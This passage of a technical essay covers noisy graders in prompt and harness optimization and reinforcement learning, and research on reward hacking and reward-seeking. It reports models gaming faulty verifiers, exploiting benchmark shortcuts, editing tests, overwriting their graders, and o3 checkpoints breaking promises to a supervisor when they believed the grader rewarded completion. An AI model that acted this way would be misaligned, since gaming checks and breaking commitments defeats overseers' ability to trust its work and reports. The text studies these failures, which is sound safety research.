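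Lock-in probably explains part of this. When a greedy loop reuses the same evaluation set, each lucky version it accepts raises the score that later versions must beat. Adding a second threshold can therefore reject real improvements without preventing much more harm. The results also depend on how much room there is for improvement. On Banking77, where rewriting barely helped, the significance test with 16 items never accepted a change and so lost nothing.

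ZayxShawn's rule treats each comparison as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 for every item that only the new version gets right, and by 0.5 for every item that only the incumbent gets right. It accepts the change if the stake reaches 20. A change that is no improvement has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. In runs with one large improvement hidden among noisy proposals, the rule accepted only that improvement. But the 5% limit applies to each proposal separately, so a hundred useless proposals could produce up to five false acceptances on average. The limit also assumes a single proposal and fresh items, and picking the best of four rewrites on a reused set breaks both assumptions. Reaching 20 takes at least eight more wins than losses, which a set of 16 items rarely provides.

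### An agent harness that stopped improving

A harness is the code and text around a model that let it work as an agent, including its prompts, tools and memory. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose two harness edits per round for a trip-planning agent. They used a program to score the plans from 0 to 1 on 48 development tasks and kept 72 other tasks for the final evaluation.

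Running the same harness again on all the development tasks gave scores with a typical standard deviation of 0.023. The researchers therefore averaged four runs for every harness, which halves this error, and treated differences below 0.035 as noise. They also prove a limit on how much the best of K candidates' scores can overstate its true value on average:

overstatement ≤ σ_X·√(2 ln K).

The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates, and the right-hand side bounds the average of that largest error. The bound holds even if the candidates differ in quality and their errors are correlated, but the errors must have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. For 10 to 30 candidates, the bound is about 0.05 to 0.06 with single runs and 0.025 to 0.030 with four. The single-run range is above the 0.035 noise line, so a single-run search could show a sizeable gain without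 finding any real improvement.

The researchers measured each accepted harness again before the next round. In three rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model, scores of 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 fell to 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305. The researchers chose these examples, and the second measurements are noisy too. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the three accepted harnesses had the same average score in both measurements.

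The new measurement matters because, in an earlier run, one lucky score became the standard for later comparisons and the loop then rejected eight proposals in a row. This resembles lock-in, but rerunning the harness can fix it because the noise differs between runs. Rerunning would not have helped in Hu and Tang's loops, which would have needed new items because the same instruction gave nearly the same answers to the same items.

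Most of the improvement was real, since scores also rose on the 72 held-out tasks, from 0.164 to 0.297 for the smaller model and from 0.323 to 0.442 for the larger one. Both loops then levelled off far below the maximum score of 1. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the information the proposing model received, not to noise. That information included many statistics about blocked actions and repeated tool calls, but no summary of why finished plans scored badly. The edits accordingly reduced repeated calls and, for the smaller model, led the agent to finish more plans, but they didn't reduce the share of finished but poor plans. The explanation is plausible, but the one attempt to supply the missing summary, with a different model, produced no measurable gain. Training the smaller model's weights raised its held-out score further, to 0.379, so its loop had levelled off below the best achievable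 score.

### What a separate held-out check corrects

A developer can measure a loop's real gain by scoring the first and last versions on items the loop did not use to choose between versions. Hu and Tang tested this check with 64 items, which required 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-item loop uses for selection. The loop's reported gain was too high by 10.8 points on average, and the check removed this bias. The check's typical error was still 5.7 points, compared with 15.5 for the reported gain, and the average true gain was only 6.2. Near the ceiling, where real gains may be a point or two, a useful check needs several hundred items or more.

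The check corrects the estimate but doesn't recover the better versions that noisy selection discarded. The check is also unbiased only while its results don't influence the search. If the developer sees a disappointing result, changes the loop and checks again on the same items, those items gradually become another selection set.

Held-out items can also share a weakness with the selection items. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, distinguish shortcuts that work on particular tasks from those that work across a whole benchmark. A harness that recognises one question and opens the right document gains nothing on new questions, but one that relies on where the benchmark usually places its evidence will do better on the held-out questions too. To expose such shortcuts, they changed how the tasks were presented but not the tasks themselves. On 21 held-out programming tasks, changing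 the formatting and the order of fields in the tools' output cut one optimized harness's gain from 8.57 to 3.81 points. That difference is equivalent to one task out of 21, so it illustrates the problem but is a poor measure of its size.

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in the harnesses. In a simulated household benchmark, one optimized harness reached 100% on the search tasks without calling the language model, because its code listed where each object was likely to be. The researchers disabled the shortcuts they found and measured how far the score fell. Across 21 cases with a statistically clear gain on the search tasks, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average. Giving the original harness as much computing time as the optimized one could match a further 14% of the gain. Selecting with a validation set did not reliably prevent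 the overfitting.

A held-out score also doesn't show whether the search was a good use of its budget. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that, on a set of command-line tasks, optimized harnesses did no better than using the same budget for more attempts, and they generalized poorly to new tasks. On two sets of games, however, tailoring the harness to each task beat a search with the same budget.

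New items don't remove the grader's stable errors, such as a reward model's preference for long answers, so the developer also needs a more trusted measure of quality.

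## Training on noisy scores, and whether it teaches a model to pursue reward

Best-of-N uses each score once, to choose an answer. Reinforcement learning accumulates the effects of many thousands of scores in the model's weights, so recurring errors build up while others mostly cancel.

### How errors add up over many updates

Suppose half of a model's answers begin with a short summary, and those answers score 0.01 higher on average. Training will then make summaries more common. The strength of this push depends on the covariance between the score and the presence of a summary, which has two parts:

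Cov(U, summary) = Cov(V, summary) + Cov(X, summary).

Fresh noise adds nothing to the second part on average because it is unrelated to what the answer contains, but a stable preference for summaries does. Training depends only on the total, so it can't distinguish a summary that improves the answer from one that only raises the score.

Fresh noise does make the total harder to measure. In the late-stage pool from earlier (quality spread 0.02, error spread 0.05), measuring a difference of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 460 graded answers, compared with 64 if the grader were perfect. Fresh noise multiplies the number of answers needed by 1/r, which is about 7 near the ceiling but only 1.1 early in development. It therefore slows training much more near the ceiling, but it doesn't change the direction of training.

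Long runs can average out a lot of noise. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 128,000 graded answers per run. In the late-stage pool, that many answers would be enough to measure the effect of a summary to within about 0.0003, if the model didn't change during the run. But a run this sensitive to small differences in quality is equally sensitive to the grader's small preferences.

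Papers on this subject usually call a pass/fail grader a verifier. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors. If the errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, the average gap in score between correct and wrong answers is

J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate.

The test suite in the earlier example accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of correct ones, so J is 0.68. Training should move in the right direction at about two-thirds of its normal speed. Training gets no useful signal if J is zero, and it favours wrong answers if J is negative.

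### Dividing scores by their spread

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method, draws a group of answers to each prompt and gives each one an "advantage":

A_i = (U_i − Ū) / (s + ε).

Here Ū is the group's average score, s is the standard deviation of its scores, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The table shows the advantages in three groups of eight answers. In the second and third groups, all eight answers are equally good, so the differences in score are error.

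| Scores in the group | Advantages with the division | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 1, four at 0 | +0.94 and −0.94 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| Four at 0.98, four at 0.96 | +0.94 and −0.94 | +0.01 and −0.01 |
| One at 0.98, seven at 0.97 | +2.47 and −0.35 | +0.009 and −0.001 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a disagreement of two hundredths of a point as much influence as the difference between right and wrong. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that rescaling a group's scores never changes its advantages (if ε is zero), and that the squared advantages in a group of eight always sum to seven. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores.

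If the error is fresh, these large updates point in random directions and average out, though they add a lot of noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum variance of GRPO's updates for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of its scores. If the error is stable, the updates all point in the same direction. A preference worth 0.01 is 0.19 standard deviations of the scores in the late-stage pool and 0.06 in the early one, so it has about three times as much influence per group near the ceiling. Making the grader more repeatable without removing the preference increases this influence further, because it reduces the spread of the scores while the preference stays the same size.

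Dividing by the spread of each prompt's scores matters most when a batch mixes prompts near the ceiling with harder ones, because it shifts weight towards the prompts whose scores differ least. If every prompt had the same spread, the division would only change the size of the updates.

Pass/fail scores limit the distortion. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one fail, the standard deviation lies between 0.354 and 0.535, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.5. Rubric marks and reward-model scores have no such limit, because their standard deviation can be arbitrarily small.

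*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the division with both kinds of score. It models the score as true utility plus noise, as in U = V + X, and predicts that the division hurts when noise accounts for most of the spread. The paper trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended requests with a reward model's scores, then used GPT-4o to compare its answers with other models' answers. Removing the division raised the win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts. The paper repeated the comparison with two rewards that also encouraged diversity. Across the three rewards and three measures of quality, removing the division helped in eight of nine comparisons. Removing it made little difference in mathematics, where answers were marked right or wrong and the scores contained no noise.

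This fits the prediction, but removing the division also changes the size of the updates, which may explain part of the gain. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when one answer in eight passes, removing the division shrinks the advantages by nearly a factor of three.

### Prompts that every answer passes

If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains two variants of GRPO that change how training handles the spread of scores in a group. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the spread, and DAPO drops groups whose answers all received the same score.

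Dropping these groups saves computing time, but near the ceiling it can leave training with failures that are mostly false rejects. Suppose 99% of answers to a prompt are correct and the test suite has the error rates given above. All eight answers in a group then pass about 80% of the time. In the groups DAPO keeps, about three-quarters of the failing answers are actually correct. If the developer fills the batch with more groups like these, false rejects make up much of what the model learns from.

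With finely graded rubric scores, the filter removes almost no groups, because eight equally good answers marked between 0.96 and 0.98 don't tie. A developer could instead drop groups whose spread is no larger than the variation between repeat marks of the same answer. This would remove many groups whose scores differ only through fresh noise, along with some whose answers differ slightly in quality.

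*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines the opposite approach, which restores a signal by adding artificial zero-score answers to a group in which every answer passed. Adding one zero to eight passes gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight raises it to 0.97. The paper reports that a larger advantage doesn't improve performance. The added zeros make all eight correct answers more likely but provide no information about which of them is better.

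### Training with faulty verifiers

Egashira and colleagues compared fresh noise and stable error directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of several long decimal numbers, a task where a program can compute the right answer. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a correct verifier. They then introduced one kind of error into the verifier at a time.

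| Error in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Randomly rejects 50% of correct answers | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning while the model changes its format |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
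| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to almost zero |

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault. They also report that OLMo's final accuracy was somewhat lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random.

The two words had different effects because models answered differently when they used them. Models trained with the "Certainly" fault added the word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, while those trained with the "python" fault wrote Python-like code and invented its output. To predict these outcomes, the researchers define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, under a correct verifier, of the answers that contain it. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common triggers with a positive one usually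 led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training.

A verifier's error rate before training poorly predicted how well the trained models did. One verifier accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. When the researchers changed it to accept near misses on only one side, its error rate before training fell, but the trained models did worse.

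The main runs used DAPO, which drops unanimous groups, and the results were similar with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. Neither change therefore protects against an error that the model can learn to produce. Using a correct verifier every tenth step mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using one every second step.

In other experiments, models also tolerated a lot of random error, though some tolerated much less. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) frames the issue as whether noise changes only the speed of learning or also where it ends. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the scores for 40% of questions left Qwen2.5-7B at 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In another experiment, which used runs with a fixed length and a KL penalty, random errors lowered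 performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

Random grader error slows training, and with a KL penalty it can also lower the model's final performance. The error multiplies the useful signal by J but leaves the penalty unchanged, so a penalty of strength β acts like one of strength β/J. With a J of 0.68, the penalty is effectively about one and a half times as strong, and the model ends training closer to where it started.

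Some errors recur but affect only one question, such as a wrong entry in an answer key. Two papers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that performance on test questions usually stayed close to normal with up to 30% wrong references. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses at 20% to 30% and no safe level. The papers may disagree partly about how large a loss matters, since Gupta and Joshi put the second paper's average loss at 1.5 points with 10% wrong references and 9.8 points when all were wrong.

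The first paper also found that models whose training scores levelled off sooner were less robust to wrong references. Llama learned wrong references nearly as fast as correct ones, which the paper takes as a sign of memorisation. A model with nothing left to learn from the correct entries can still raise its score by memorising the wrong ones.

### Rubrics that reward what is easy to add

A rubric lets a grader give more than two scores, so in principle it can separate an excellent answer from a very good one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that training results depend on how accurate scores are among the best answers, which measures of overall accuracy miss. Consistent with this, Gupta and Joshi report that training with a checklist judge produced better models than training with specialised reward models, although the judge was less accurate on a standard test of graders.

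Rubrics tend to reward adding content. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items for 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something. Training raised the share of such items satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%. For items that penalise unwanted content, the share satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and made more incorrect claims, though the paper notes that these correlations don't establish the cause.

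An answer near the ceiling may already include everything useful. A rubric of this kind can still reward further additions, but it puts little weight on the harm they do. A more accurate judge wouldn't help, because the fault is in the criteria.

### Penalties for leaving the starting model

Developers use a KL penalty partly to limit such damage. The objective uses each output's average score, in which fresh noise already cancels out, so X here means stable error.

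Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail if the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error above t is t^(−3) among the starting model's outputs. A new model could behave like the starting one but, with probability 1/t, write an output whose error exceeds t. This adds about one point to the average score, whatever t is. The KL divergence from the starting model is 0.37 nats for t = 10 but only 0.013 for t = 1,000, and it approaches zero as t grows. In the same way, a model can gain any number of points with almost no KL divergence while nearly all its answers stay the same. If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 5 nats for t = 10 and 500 for t = 1,000.

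When error is independent and light-tailed and quality has no ceiling, weakening the penalty provably raises true quality without limit, as raising a threshold does. With a ceiling, the ideal solution weights each output by e^(V/β)·e^(X/β), where V is true quality, X is error and β is the strength of the penalty. If the error is independent of quality, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of quality. Average quality therefore approaches the ceiling as β falls, however large the error is, provided the error's tail is lighter than exponential.

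Fitting the grader's error still uses most of the permitted KL divergence. If all the error in the late-stage pool were stable, the model would gain 37% as much as it would with a perfect grader at the same divergence. The proportion is the same in best-of-sixteen.

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score prevents the heavy-tailed failure, so it can't occur with a rubric scored from 0 to 1. They also caution that their low-divergence solutions are only one family of high-scoring models, and that the training process determines which one a developer gets.

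*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) proposes a different penalty. It assumes only that score and quality have a positive correlation ρ under the starting policy, and it defines reward hacking as training on the score until true quality falls below its starting level. The penalty uses the χ² divergence, which is the average squared relative change in probability, applied to the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. For a model that writes a single answer, the occupancy measure is the distribution of answers.

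According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on that work, the penalty's strength is σ_U·√(1 − ρ²). If the error is independent of quality, this equals σ_X. The guarantee holds because the average of a quantity with standard deviation s under the starting policy can shift by at most s·√χ². The part of the score that is uncorrelated with quality can therefore rise by at most σ_U·√(1 − ρ²)·√χ², and any larger gain in score must include a gain in quality.

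For example, training a model to write only answers like its current top sixteenth gives a χ² divergence of 15. In the early pool, the score rises by 0.31 and the uncorrelated part can explain at most 0.19, so true quality must rise by at least 0.12. In the late pool, the score rises by 0.11, and the uncorrelated part could explain all of it. A smaller shift, with a divergence of 0.25, can guarantee an improvement in the late pool, but the guaranteed improvement is at most about 0.002.

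Unlike the KL result, this guarantee allows error to depend on quality. It still requires a positive correlation, which can disappear near the ceiling if the features the grader rewards make answers worse. In simulated environments where agents are known to exploit faulty rewards, Laidlaw and co-authors found that penalising occupancy measures improved true reward in every case. The χ² version often gave a higher true reward than the KL version and was less sensitive to the penalty's strength.

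### From leftover error to reward-seeking

The experiments with faulty verifiers show that models can learn to produce particular errors. A more serious possibility is that a model learns to pursue high scores in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. An argument that training near the ceiling produces reward-seeking has five premises:

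1. The model has exhausted the legitimate gains.
2. The remaining differences in score are therefore error.
3. That error is predictable.
4. Training strengthens whatever predicts it.
5. What predicts it is reasoning about the grader.

Legitimate gains rarely run out on every prompt at once. A model with an average quality of 0.94 may be at the ceiling on most prompts and still have much to learn on the rest. Models can also learn to exploit a grader before legitimate gains run out, as the models that learned the "python" trick did, starting from about 20% accuracy. Exploitation may become more likely as those gains run out, however. Gupta and Joshi describe models that could overwrite the program evaluating them and that cheated most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

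Whether the remaining differences are error depends on the grader. In one experiment in the same survey, a weak judge scored medical answers against a rubric during training. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%, which is close to a direct measurement of a rising noise share. A strong judge showed no such trend. If every answer passes an accurate test suite, no differences remain for training to act on.

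A model cannot predict fresh noise, because nothing about an answer indicates whether its next mark will be too high. Stable error is sometimes predictable because it can depend on features of the answer, such as its wording. When researchers trained a model on the scores of a grader that marks individual reasoning steps, 43% of the gain in score vanished once they rephrased the answers, so the grader had been rewarding the wording. A model can predict a wrong answer key only if it has memorised the question, which does not help it on new questions.

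Training also strengthens only behaviour the model already produces at least occasionally. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. In the arithmetic experiments, models didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Training can strengthen a behaviour without making the model pursue reward. Højmark and colleagues cite Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without reasoning about reward or even representing it. Training changes whatever produced the rewarded answer, which may be a habit unrelated to the idea of a grader.

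The last premise is therefore the weakest. If a grader slightly overrates answers that begin with a summary, the model can learn a habit of writing summaries. One example in the survey is a judge that was easily misled by phrases that introduce reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". These outputs earned high scores, but a model doesn't need to think about the judge to produce them.

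### The case that reasoning about the grader wins anyway

A habit raises the score only when the grader shares the preference that produced it. Suppose a model trains on ten kinds of task with ten graders, each with a different preference worth 0.01. A model with a single habit gains 0.01 on a tenth of the prompts, while a model that can work out what each grader prefers gains 0.01 on all of them. A model with ten habits, one for each kind of task, would gain just as much. Reasoning about graders has a clear advantage mainly on unfamiliar tasks, for which the model has no habit yet. The last premise is therefore more plausible when training is varied and includes visible clues about grading than when a model trains for a long time against one fixed judge.

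Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a more general case with its behavioral selection model, which says we should expect AIs to have patterns of thought, including motivations, whose resulting behaviour leads training to select those patterns. An AI motivated to help the user and one motivated to score highly do equally well if the grader is perfect. If the grader has stable errors, the second can do slightly better, and near the ceiling this may be the largest difference left between them.

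Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that avoids unnecessary instrumental reasoning. But according to the post, these properties also favour similar motives, which it calls fitness-seeking, so the argument doesn't single out reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that the selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives. It also notes that motives that produce nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to very different results in deployment.

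### What laboratories have observed

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of o3's training, before any safety training, in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They found that in tests of both capability and alignment, the model increasingly reasoned about how a task might be graded or monitored when the task didn't mention this. In one test, such reasoning became more common while the length of the model's reasoning overall stayed roughly constant, so the increase wasn't just a result of thinking for longer. The model also searched its working files for a grader more often.

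But successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments during this period. This fits poorly with the argument from leftover error, because the model learned to think about graders without collecting much undeserved reward. A likely explanation is that such reasoning also helps with honest work. For example, a programmer who considers what hidden tests might check will write better code. Reasoning about the grader could therefore grow throughout training because it improves true quality, even if performance is not near a ceiling.

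A model can reason about a grader without that reasoning determining what it does. Højmark and colleagues tested whether such reasoning affects behavior by changing models' beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to finish a coding task.

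| Model | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early o3 checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late o3 checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The researchers also used neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the documents described a conflict between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was strong on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two, and all the evidence about change over training comes from a single run.

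The clearest evidence that exploitable error helps teach a model to pursue reward comes from two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where editing the tests earned full reward. In the one based on gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader's preferred coding style shifted behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. Coding style has nothing to do with editing tests, so the training had strengthened something broader than the habit of editing them. But letting a model edit the tests is a far larger fault in a grader than slightly preferring summaries.

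Anthropic has found related signs in its own models. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signatures of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The representation was helping the model score well, but we can't tell from this result how much of the lost reward was deserved.

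### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Its author thinks that many familiar faults of current models are reflexes. For instance, Claude Opus will readily agree that a user dislikes it overstating its success, and then overstate its success again. A model flexibly trying to satisfy the user or a judge would change its behavior.

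A co-author of the belief experiments replied that models do adapt to what they believe the grader rewards. The post's author agreed but argued that this behaviour depends on context and is less common in ordinary use. The two positions are compatible, because the experiments show flexible behaviour on coding tasks, which resemble the tasks developers train models on most heavily, and a model capable of that could still have many fixed habits. Another commenter suggested that complex rubrics and realistic prompts make it harder to guess what the grader rewards, so doing what the user wants becomes the easiest way to score well.

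None of these experiments varied how close the model was to its ceiling, so they don't directly test the argument from leftover error. A researcher could test it by training copies of one model with the same grader, some on prompts they almost always answer well and others on prompts with room to improve. Adding fresh noise to the grader's scores in some runs and a small, stable preference for one style in others would separate the two kinds of error. If the argument is right, Højmark and colleagues' measure should rise most in the copies near the ceiling whose grader has the stable preference, and fresh noise alone should have little effect. If those copies acquire the preferred style but don't change it when their beliefs about the grader change, they have learned the style as a reflex.
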